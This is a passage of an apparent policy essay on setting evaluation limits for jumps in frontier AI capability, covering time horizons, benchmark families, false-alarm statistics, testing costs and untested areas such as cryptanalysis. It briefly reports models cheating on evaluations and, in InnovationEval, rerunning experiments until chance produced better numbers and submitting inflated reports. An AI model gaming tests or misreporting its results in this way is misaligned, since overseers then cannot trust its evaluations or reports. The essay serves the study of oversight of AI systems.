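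METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its comparison also needed benchmarks with some information about how long people take. In an area such as negotiation, testers would first have to decide what counts as a completed task, and an hour of talking may not be twice as hard as half an hour.

### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon estimate is less reliable when few tasks are near that length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that much of the progress in 2025 was between one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

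Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of how this affects a limit. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon was exactly 5 hours, the step could have been anything from 0.1 to 3.7 doublings, so neither an evaluator nor Anthropic could show whether Anthropic had breached a limit of one doubling. A direct comparison of the two models would probably be more precise, because they attempted the same tasks and their errors partly cancel. One doubling from 12 hours would have set the next model's limit at 24 hours, beyond the range that METR considered reliable.

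METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal's account of the update, the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

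Relying on estimates is understandable because timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. With the same number of tasks and people, each doubling of task length would double that cost. Estimates are cheaper, but the person making them can change how large a step appears. If an expert guesses that a task takes 80 hours when it really takes 40, a model that begins to solve such tasks will seem to have advanced up to one doubling more than it has.

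Testing the models is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In September, METR (2026) used just five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. A few hard tasks can provide useful evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, but they can't provide a precise number of doublings.

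A limit based on task length therefore needs a rule for steps that nobody can measure. If the evaluator may act only on a proven breach, running out of hard tasks would free the developer from the limit just as its models became most capable. It would be safer to treat an unmeasurable step as a breach until better tests are available. The developer would then have a reason to pay for long tasks in advance, and the rule for replacing saturated tests would need to be in place before the tests saturate.

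### Families drawn from real work

Testers can sample work that people already do instead of writing tasks to fill gaps in a scale. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals supply tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compare the model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons.

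This covers ordinary office work reasonably broadly, but economic output is a poor guide to which advances are dangerous. A large occupation can matter little for safety, while the few people who design pathogens or train frontier models barely affect total output. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also reject sampling by economic share or official lists of occupations, but they do so because they expect most early AI revenue to come from a few sectors where better models are especially valuable.

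GDPx has eleven domains, including cybersecurity, biology, chip design, finance and AI that improves itself, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026, so the benchmark can still measure large gains. Kan and colleagues chose the domains for their commercial importance, but several also appear on developers' lists of threats. Manipulation is missing, and choosing domains by revenue gives no reason to add it.

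Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a much narrower kind of work, discovering a new machine-learning technique. In the first version, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a model must find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen their paper. It must think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide when it has succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

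Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements from outside the task's scope. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better numbers, then submitted reports that made their results look better than they were.

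Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method, and Owen and Bye think its score mostly reflects memory. Under a step limit, an evaluator might have mistaken that score for a jump in research ability. The task also covers only one discovery, so for now it is more like one hard exam question than a domain. Epoch plans to use the same approach with other discoveries, which would make a proper family possible. The papers would have to be newer than the training data of both models in each comparison.

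### Does success carry over?

A limit on a task family is useful only if the tested tasks resemble the untested ones that matter. Task length alone is a poor guide to that resemblance. METR found that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks in its suite that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

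Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but their success improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the suite. This is encouraging for a step limit, which relies on gains on tidy tasks carrying over to messy ones, even if success rates differ.

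More recent evidence from real work is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models did less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures, using an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

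The gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Employees know their own projects and work faster than the contractors whose times METR used, and Kwa and colleagues' factor of 5 to 18 could account for much of the gap. Familiarity explains the slower growth less well, because it should affect the June and October figures about equally. The figures cover only four months at one company, but they suggest that an advance on METR's tasks may overstate the advance in real work.

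A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Testers also prefer tasks with checkable answers because they are easy to score, so the tasks that are easiest to put in a family are often the ones developers can most easily train models to do.

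Results for AI research are particularly uneven. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the experimental computing power. InnovationEval tested mostly different models, and none of them matched the human technique, even when the paper was in their training data. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Someone who measured only the first of these parts of AI research might conclude that models had already overtaken human researchers.

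Broad measures don't solve this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A step limit can go wrong in two ways when test results don't carry over to practice. A model may improve sharply on the tests but hardly at all in practice, and the limit would then delay a harmless release. Or it may become much better at messy, poorly defined work while its score on tidy tasks barely moves, and the limit would miss the advance. The second mistake is more dangerous, and adding more automatically scored tasks would do little to prevent it. A domain such as AI research should therefore include some task families that experts score by hand. These should have their own limit, because averaging them with the more numerous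 automatically scored tasks could hide a jump in judgement. METR's judgement tasks are a start, but there are still only a few.

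## How finely to divide: false alarms and the cost of testing

A separate limit for expert-graded tasks makes a jump in judgement harder to hide, and the same is true of any other narrow area. But every measured gain contains some random error, so each extra limit makes a harmless model more likely to breach one by chance. Each extra domain also needs enough tasks to give a reliable result, and those tasks cost money.

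### How false alarms add up

Take the earlier example of 24 task families with a typical gain of 2 points and a limit of 5, but suppose that no family has a spike. Suppose too that each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical size of its random error. A family breaches the limit by luck if its error exceeds 3 points, or 1.5 standard errors. With errors that follow the usual bell curve, this happens 6.7% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of a false alarm in one domain and the errors are independent, the overall false-alarm rate for $m$ domains is:

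$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

For 24 families tested separately, that is 81%. The rule would hold up four out of five harmless models.

Larger domains have smaller errors because the errors of different families partly cancel in the average. A domain of four families has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$ point, so a false alarm now requires the average to be off by three standard errors. Six such domains have an overall false-alarm rate of about 0.8%.

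Suppose one family's true gain is 10 points. The average gain in its four-family domain is 4 points, which is within the limit, but a test of that family alone would detect the spike about 99% of the time.

| Families in each domain | Number of domains | Chance of any false alarm without a spike | Chance of catching a 10-point gain in one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 81% | 99% |
| 2 | 12 | 19% | 76% |
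| 3 | 8 | 4% | 39% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.003% | 0.2% |

None of these partitions does both jobs well. Even the 16% in the fourth row comes from chance, because the domain's true gain is within the limit and only measurement error can push the measured gain over it.

The results also depend on how close ordinary progress comes to the limit. If every family truly gained 4 points instead of 2, even the six larger domains would produce a false alarm 65% of the time. A family with a true gain of 4.9 points will exceed a limit of 5 nearly half the time, even if extra tasks halve the standard error. Whoever sets the limits should therefore leave a clear gap between the usual gain and the limit.

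Errors are seldom fully independent, because one fault in the testing software can raise many scores at once. If the errors in any two families had a correlation of 0.5, the overall false-alarm rate would fall from 81% to about 44% for 24 separate families, but rise from 0.8% to about 8% for six domains of four families each. Averaging doesn't cancel shared errors, so coarse domains are less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

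### Why a standard error of 2 points is hard to achieve

Part of the error in a measured gain comes from chance in each attempt, since a model may solve a task on one try and fail on the next. The rest comes from the choice of tasks, because another 50 tasks from the same family would have shown a somewhat different gain. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two for a single model's score, and the same approach works for the gain between two models. With $M$ tasks and $N$ attempts at each task by each model:

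$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2 + v/N}{M}$$

Here $\tau$ is how much the true gain varies from task to task, and $v$ is the sum of each model's variance on a single attempt. More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Suppose that the true gain varies by 12 points between tasks and that both models succeed about half the time, which is when chance matters most. The standard errors for a family of 50 tasks are then:

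| Attempts at each task | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 points |
| 8 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 1.7 points |

Reaching the example's 2 points would therefore take 5,000 attempts by each model in every family. About 1,290 tasks attempted once each would give the same precision with a quarter of the computing, but it would require writing 1,240 more tasks.

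A developer could avoid the 1.7-point floor by defining the limit as a gain on those 50 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu note that enough attempts can make the error in a fixed benchmark's average as small as one likes. But the limit would then apply only to those 50 tasks, and a regulator presumably cares about the ability they are supposed to represent.

Testing both models on the same tasks makes the measured gain more precise, because a task that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference question by question for this reason. If two scores each have a standard error of 4 points, the standard error of the gain is 5.7 points when their errors are uncorrelated and 4 points when the correlation is 0.5.

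Miller also gives formulas for tests whose questions are related to each other. Ten versions of each of five puzzles provide much less information than 50 unrelated puzzles, and a tester who ignores this will understate the error. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

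### Stricter standards and what they cost

The simplest remedy for too many false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted overall rate among the tests. For an overall rate of 5% across 24 families, each family's rate can be only 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. The limit must then be 2.87 standard errors above the typical gain. Because the limit is 3 points above the typical gain, the standard error must fall from 2 points to about 1.05. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so each family needs about 3.65 times as many tasks, or 183 instead of 50. The whole partition grows from 1,200 tasks to 4,392.

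A developer could keep the 50 tasks and raise the measured gain that counts as a breach from 5 points to about 7.7. That also brings the overall false-alarm rate down to 5%, but the chance of catching a 10-point spike falls from 99% to 87%, and that of catching a 7-point spike from 84% to 36%. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) makes this general complaint about the Bonferroni correction, that it reduces false alarms but misses more effects.

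Either version works only if the standard error is right. If a tester reports a standard error of 1.05 points and the true figure is twice that, which is the middle of Messing's range, the overall false-alarm rate is about 85% instead of 5%. Checking the error calculation may matter more than choosing the best correction. Testers can check it by testing the same model twice as if it were two models and seeing how often it appears to breach a limit.

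Holm's method is a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni with the same guarantee. It starts from each family's p-value, which here is the chance that a family with a true gain of 2 points would show at least the measured gain by luck. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on until one fails. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied the method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a question-by-question comparison might have confirmed more of the gaps, but few dangerous domains will ever have 14,000 questions.

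Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged domains that are false alarms. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is no more than $0.05k/24$. It then flags those $k$ families. Suppose four families have measured gains of 8, 7.6, 7.2 and 7 points, each with a standard error of 2, and the other twenty gain about 2 points:

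| Measured gain | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 7.6 | 0.0026 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 |
| 7.2 | 0.0047 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 |
| 7.0 | 0.0062 | 0.0021 | 0.0083 |

Bonferroni and Holm's method flag only the first family, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four. But the first cut-off is the same in both columns, so Benjamini–Hochberg offers no advantage when only one family spikes. If one breach is enough to hold up a model, the number of other breaches hardly matters to that decision. Controlling the false discovery rate is more useful afterwards, when testers must decide which families to investigate.

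### Pooling related domains

Gelman and colleagues would rather avoid corrections altogether. They estimate all the effects together in a multilevel model, which pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average of its group. In a simple version:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{measured gain} + (1 - w) \times \text{group average}, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Here $s$ is how much the true gains usually differ between families. The larger the standard error, the more the estimate relies on the other families. This makes sense for related families, such as several kinds of network attack, when each family has only a few tasks.

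Pooling can also hide a real jump, which is what a step limit is meant to catch. Suppose the group average is 2 points, true gains usually differ by about 1 point, and the standard error is 2. Then $w$ is 0.2, and a lucky measurement of 6 points becomes a sensible 2.8. But a measurement of 10 points becomes 3.6, which is within the limit, even if the jump is real. With 183 tasks instead of 50, the same 10-point measurement becomes about 5.8 and breaches the limit. Pooling assumes that gains in related families are similar, which makes a large jump seem improbable, so a developer shouldn't use the pooled estimate to dismiss a breach. The estimate is better for judging a typical gain or deciding where more tests are worthwhile.

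In a laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks on tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Across all participants, no single task showed a significant difference between the two groups. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is useful for judging laboratory work as a whole, but it can't rule out a much larger effect on one step.

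Government testers have used similar statistical models to analyse tests of hacking ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries tested two open AI models, with ten attempts at each task, and analysed the results with a multilevel framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Screening first, then retesting

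When a partition has many small domains, testers can run a small test in each one, rather than a large one, and retest only the domains that seem to have jumped. A domain that hasn't really jumped then causes a false alarm only if it appears to jump by chance in both tests.

In the example, a screen with 50 tasks per family would flag 1.6 harmless families on average. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each retest needs only 78 new tasks, because the screen has already removed most of the false alarms. Lowering the screen's cut-off to 4 points sends more families to a retest, which then needs 110 tasks, but catches more of the smaller spikes:

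| Design | Tasks each model attempts, on average | Overall false-alarm rate | Catches a 7-point spike | Catches a 10-point spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, breach above 5 | 1,200 | 81% | 84% | 99% |
| 50 tasks, breach above 7.7 | 1,200 | 5% | 36% | 87% |
| 183 tasks, breach above 5 | 4,392 | 5% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Screen above 5, then 78 new tasks | 1,325 | 5% | 75% | 99% |
| Screen above 4, then 110 new tasks | 1,620 | 5% | 87% | 99.9% |

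The last design is probably the best trade-off. It misses more 7-point spikes than the 183-task test, but each model attempts just over a third as many tasks.

The saving is mainly in running the tests, because developers or auditors must prepare reserve tasks for all 24 families without knowing which will need a retest. The last design requires 3,840 tasks, not far below the 4,392 in the single large test. The reserve tasks must also be absent from the training data. If the original tasks leaked into it, a retest with similar leaked tasks will repeat the error instead of exposing it.

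Developers already test models in stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may start with part of a benchmark and use the rest if the first results come close to an area of concern. Some also decide in advance how large an increase in performance will trigger a fuller assessment. Automated comparisons with older models can take only days, while closer tests of a particular ability take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

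However, a screen needs different tasks from a leaderboard designed to use little computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes methods that cut the computing for older benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order. For agents, which act over many steps, the best general method cuts it by only a factor of 2 to 3.5. That method keeps tasks that past models solved 30 to 70% of the time. These tasks are good for ranking models, but a spike may appear first on tasks that no earlier model could do, and a screen without those tasks would miss it.

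### Averages and maximums detect different things

The procedure so far tests each family separately and counts a breach in any one as a breach overall. This is a test of the maximum, because the largest gain decides the result. Testers could instead average the gains across all 24 families and check whether the average is higher than expected.

Averaging 24 equally precise results divides the standard error by $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9, but it divides a gain in one family by 24. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the average must exceed its expected value by 1.645 of its own standard errors. For an even chance of detection, extra progress confined to one family must therefore be:

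$$24 \times \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 8.1 \text{ standard errors}$$

The maximum needs only about 2.9, the Bonferroni cut-off. With the example's standard error of 2 points, that is roughly 16 points above the typical gain for the average and 6 points for the maximum. If all 24 families improve a little, the order reverses:

| Extra progress | Needed for an even chance with the average | Needed for an even chance with the maximum |
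|---|---|---|
| In one family | 8.1 standard errors | 2.9 |
| In four families | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| In five families | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| In all 24 families | 0.34 | about 1 |

The two tests are about equally good when the extra progress is in four or five families. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how to detect a real effect in a small fraction of a much larger number of results. They found a similar boundary near the square root of the total. When fewer results than that are affected, a sum of the evidence can miss them entirely. The maximum works as well as any method when no more than roughly the fourth root of the total are affected. Donoho and Jin also proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has the same detection limit as the maximum.

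Between those two boundaries, a method called higher criticism does better than either. It grew out of a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance:

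$$\text{HC} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\text{share significant} - \alpha)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

A value of 2 or more suggests that not all the breaches are false alarms. In the example, each family has a 6.7% chance of a false alarm, so one or two breaches are unremarkable. Five breaches give a score of 2.8 and would deserve attention, even if none was large. Donoho and Jin's full method takes the largest value of this score over many significance levels. But the advantages they proved appear only with very many tests, and their simulation used a million. With 24 families, the full method probably adds little to a simple count of breaches.

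Testers can also combine evidence over time, since each new model gives another measurement in every family. A common method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each gain is above or below an allowance, resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. With an allowance of 3 points, a family that gains 4.5 points with every model never breaches the limit of 5, but its total reaches 6 after four models. A second limit, set on the total, would catch this steady climb.

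Research on monitoring many data streams has found the same conflict between sums and maximums. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows how the delay before detection depends on the fraction of streams that change, and that adding up the streams' running totals detects a change slowly when few of them change. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (2023) explains that methods that assume every stream has changed include noise from those that haven't. For rare changes, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends watching the maximum. A factory sensor may take thousands of readings, but a developer that releases a model every six months would need two years to collect the four readings in the CUSUM example. Running totals are therefore too slow to replace a limit on each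 step, though they can supplement it.

A developer can test both the average and the maximum, because both use the same results. If the developer splits the 5% error budget equally between the two tests, a gain in a single family must be about 3.1 standard errors to have an even chance of detection, up from 2.9 with the maximum alone. A gain in every family must be about 0.40 standard errors, up from 0.34 with the average alone. Because this loss of sensitivity is small, a developer can add a lower overall limit to the separate ones and cover both kinds of gain, as long as it counts all of them when calculating the false-alarm rate.

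### What the tests cost

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks. Eight attempts at every task would have brought the total to about $320,000. The average was only $1.84 per attempt, but a precise partition needs a very large number of them. With 100 attempts per task, as in the earlier calculation, the costs for one new model would be:

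| Design | Attempts | Computing cost at $1.84 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks in each of 24 families | 120,000 | $221,000 |
| 183 tasks in each of 24 families | 439,200 | $808,000 |
| Screen above 4, then 110 new tasks | about 162,000 | $298,000 |

These figures would be affordable for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, though not for most universities. They also assume fairly cheap tasks. Prices for one pass through a single benchmark vary enormously:

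| Benchmark | Work tested | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software problems that include images | Over $2,200 for the most expensive model |
| GAIA | General tasks for an AI assistant | Up to $2,829 |
| EarthVerse | Earth science and natural hazards | $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

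The first figure comes from *EarlyEval* (2026), which tries to save money by predicting an agent's result before the agent finishes. The third comes from *EarthVerse* (2026), and the other two come from Hugging Face. PaperBench costs $475 per paper. At that rate, 5,000 attempts at similar tasks would cost about $2.4 million for a single family, so nobody is likely to measure such a domain to within 2 points.

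Grading can also be expensive. PaperBench's standard AI judge costs $66 per paper, and a stronger one would cost about $830. The cost of human experts is harder to estimate, but suppose an expert takes two hours to grade each result and charges $100 an hour. Grading one attempt per task by each of two models would then cost $20,000 for 50 tasks and about $73,000 for 183. A single attempt at each task would still leave a large random error, so expert-graded domains will usually need wider limits.

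Some domains are expensive to test because the tasks require costly materials. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a client wanted a hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty tasks with a different flaw in each could cost up to $5 million, and 183 tasks up to about $18 million. Measuring any domain by time horizon adds the cost of timing people on the tasks. This takes 3,200 hours of specialist work for 50 long tasks and would take about 11,700 hours for 183.

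Biology capabilities can be tested with questions that are cheap to reuse or with very slow experiments. METR (2026) puts the cost of Hong and colleagues' trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. Testers can give the same questions to each new model, but a trial needs new participants, since people who have already learned the techniques are no longer novices. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

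Even then, the trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet-only group to complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6% did, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. With success rates this low, detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% four times out of five would take roughly 340 people in each group. If the trial tested one of 24 domains that together were allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would take about 750 in each group.

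The trial also has a result that is tempting to single out. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without it (p = 0.025). That would be significant if it were the only test, but the trial compared four such tasks, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result misses.

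METR suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still reflect real ability. This is another form of two-stage testing, though the second stage may come after the model's release. METR accepts that delay only where a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards later, which rules out models with published weights because the company can't take them back.

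Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection, shared with other testers, that limits how much they can run. An auditor can't use a partition that requires 439,200 attempts if there isn't time to make them before the deadline. A per-domain limit should therefore specify the testers' access and time as well as the number of domains.

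### Weighing a missed spike against a needless delay

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to assess too many models closely, since missing a dangerous ability has worse consequences than running extra tests. But that preference alone doesn't justify any number of false alarms. Let $q$ be the chance that a new model has a spike, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm from missing it and $C_{\text{delay}}$ the harm from delaying a safe model. The expected harm from a partition is:

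$$q \times P(\text{miss}) \times C_{\text{miss}} + (1 - q) \times P(\text{false alarm}) \times C_{\text{delay}}$$

The case for narrow domains depends heavily on whether there is a good retest. Suppose one model in twenty has a 10-point spike in one family. With one small test per family, treating 24 families as separate domains is better than grouping them into six domains of four only if a miss is at least 18 times as harmful as a needless delay. With a screen and a retest, separate domains are better even if the two harms are about equal.

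Frequent false alarms could lead staff to take real ones less seriously. This is a problem for the crude version even if its delays may be acceptable, given that a miss in biology or hacking could easily be thousands of times worse than a two-week delay. Only about 6% of the models that set off an alarm would have a spike, so staff would investigate about sixteen models to find one. After the first ten, they would probably expect the next alarm to be false too. In hospitals, frequent harmless alarms from bedside monitors make nurses slower to respond. With the two-stage design, about half of the alarms would be real, so staff would have a much better reason to take them seriously.

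A company tired of false alarms might also weaken the rule by raising the limits, merging the domains that trigger the most alarms, or letting managers waive a breach. Each change may look reasonable because most recent alarms were false. Anthropic had a good reason to double its testing interval when frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones, but a company under commercial pressure could use a similar argument to remove a limit that was working.

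Retesting a family until it passes is a less visible way to weaken the rule. A family with a true gain of 6 points has a 31% chance of passing a single test with a standard error of 2. With three attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 67%. The rule should therefore allow only one retest, with the number of new tasks and the method for combining the results fixed in advance.

The error budget doesn't have to be divided equally among domains. Suppose three of the 24 families cover the most dangerous abilities. A developer could accept a 1% false-alarm rate in each of them and divide the remaining 2% among the other 21. With 50 tasks per family, a measured gain of about 6.7 points would then count as a breach in the three dangerous families, compared with 8.2 points in the others. With no extra tasks, the chance of catching a 7-point spike would rise from 36% to 57% in the dangerous families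 and fall to 27% in the others.

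## Jumps in areas that no test covers

However carefully a developer divides its error budget, no part of it covers an area without tests. People base threat categories on harms that somebody has described, skills on human psychology or the scores of existing models, and task families on work that people already do. Training isn't confined to these domains, so a model that learns to predict text, or to complete tasks a computer can check, may pick up abilities that nobody asked for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as loss falls, but concedes that "we may not be testing for" them.

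Adding domains doesn't solve the problem, because an ability can depend on a combination of skills that testers measure separately. Finding a new way to break a cipher, for instance, takes mathematics, programming and knowledge of past attacks. A model could improve modestly in all three and go from useless to very good at finding new attacks. The 24 task families in the earlier example form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, which is far too many to test.

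### Three kinds of gap

An area is *unimagined* if nobody who drew up the partition has thought of it. It is *untested* if somebody has thought of it but no test in the partition measures it. Nuclear weapons development is an example of an untested area, since OpenAI can't fully study it outside a classified setting. An area is *uncapped* if tests measure it but no limit applies. Only unimagined and untested areas are unlisted domains. In an uncapped area, a jump appears in the test results, but the developer has no duty to act on it.

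The remedies differ greatly in how much work they take. Capping an area that already has good tests takes little more than a decision. Building a new test can take months and, in some areas, a laboratory or a security clearance. Finding areas that nobody has thought of requires a search that may find nothing. Anyone reviewing a surprising jump should therefore check what the developer knew beforehand, because many such jumps are in areas that somebody had already thought of.

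### Mathematics in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) lists several mathematical results from the months up to July. Researchers at Google used Gemini to resolve several open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers at OpenAI used GPT to resolve his unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra. In the autumn, AI systems proved and refuted other conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

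None of the developers' threat lists compared earlier includes mathematics, so no capability threshold applied to it directly. But testers measured it constantly. Composite indices include mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes a separate mathematics score.

Research mathematics is a less clear case. Benchmarks mostly use problems whose answers the testers already know, so a model could solve them all without showing that it could find something new. People gave models open problems and learned from the results that they could do research. The ability to do research was therefore closer to untested, even though benchmark scores had been rising for years.

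Leaving mathematics uncapped was reasonable under the usual rules for choosing threats, because a proof doesn't injure anyone. But Anthropic pointed out in July that the capabilities behind its models' mathematical research also apply to cryptography. A limit on mathematics could have served as an early warning if exceeding it had required developers to test neighbouring areas but not to stop work.

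### Cryptography in 2026

Anthropic's models had already found flaws in cryptographic software, where programmers had made mistakes in implementing an algorithm. In July the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in the mathematics of the algorithms themselves:

| Target | Earlier best attack | Claude's attack | Why it broke nothing in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a proposed digital signature scheme | Expected cost of $2^{64}$ | Expected cost of $2^{38}$ | HAWK is only a candidate standard |
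| AES-128, cut to 7 rounds | Impractically slow | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical | The real cipher has 10 rounds |
| LEA, cut to 13 rounds | $2^{86}$ units of work | Under an hour on a desktop computer | The real cipher has 24 rounds |

A test that measured only whether a model could break a cipher in use would have given a score of zero both before and after these attacks. Yet according to Anthropic, language models had gone within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed for years. Weakened ciphers provide the finer scale that a step limit needs, because testers can make the task harder by adding one round to the cipher at a time.

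Anthropic also worked with academics at three universities to build CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of many ciphers. The company urged researchers to consider what they should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. By the end of July, Anthropic had considered this danger and other people could test for it.

The more serious discovery came soon afterwards, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and both companies say they test cryptographic abilities before release.

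So people had already considered cryptanalysis and tested models on it. It seems to have been a borderline case under OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking and uncapped at Anthropic, whose 2026 policy updates contain no discussion of a hacking threshold. OpenAI's threshold, which Astra had already reached, concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A mathematical weakness might count as such a flaw, but a model can find one without breaking into anything.

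Outsiders still can't measure the size of the jump. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, which is sensible but prevents anyone else from working out whether one model made the jump, and which one, or whether it took several. It is also hard to judge how serious the findings are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the same agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices could be right if the threat is serious but develops slowly.

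### Estimating the gap

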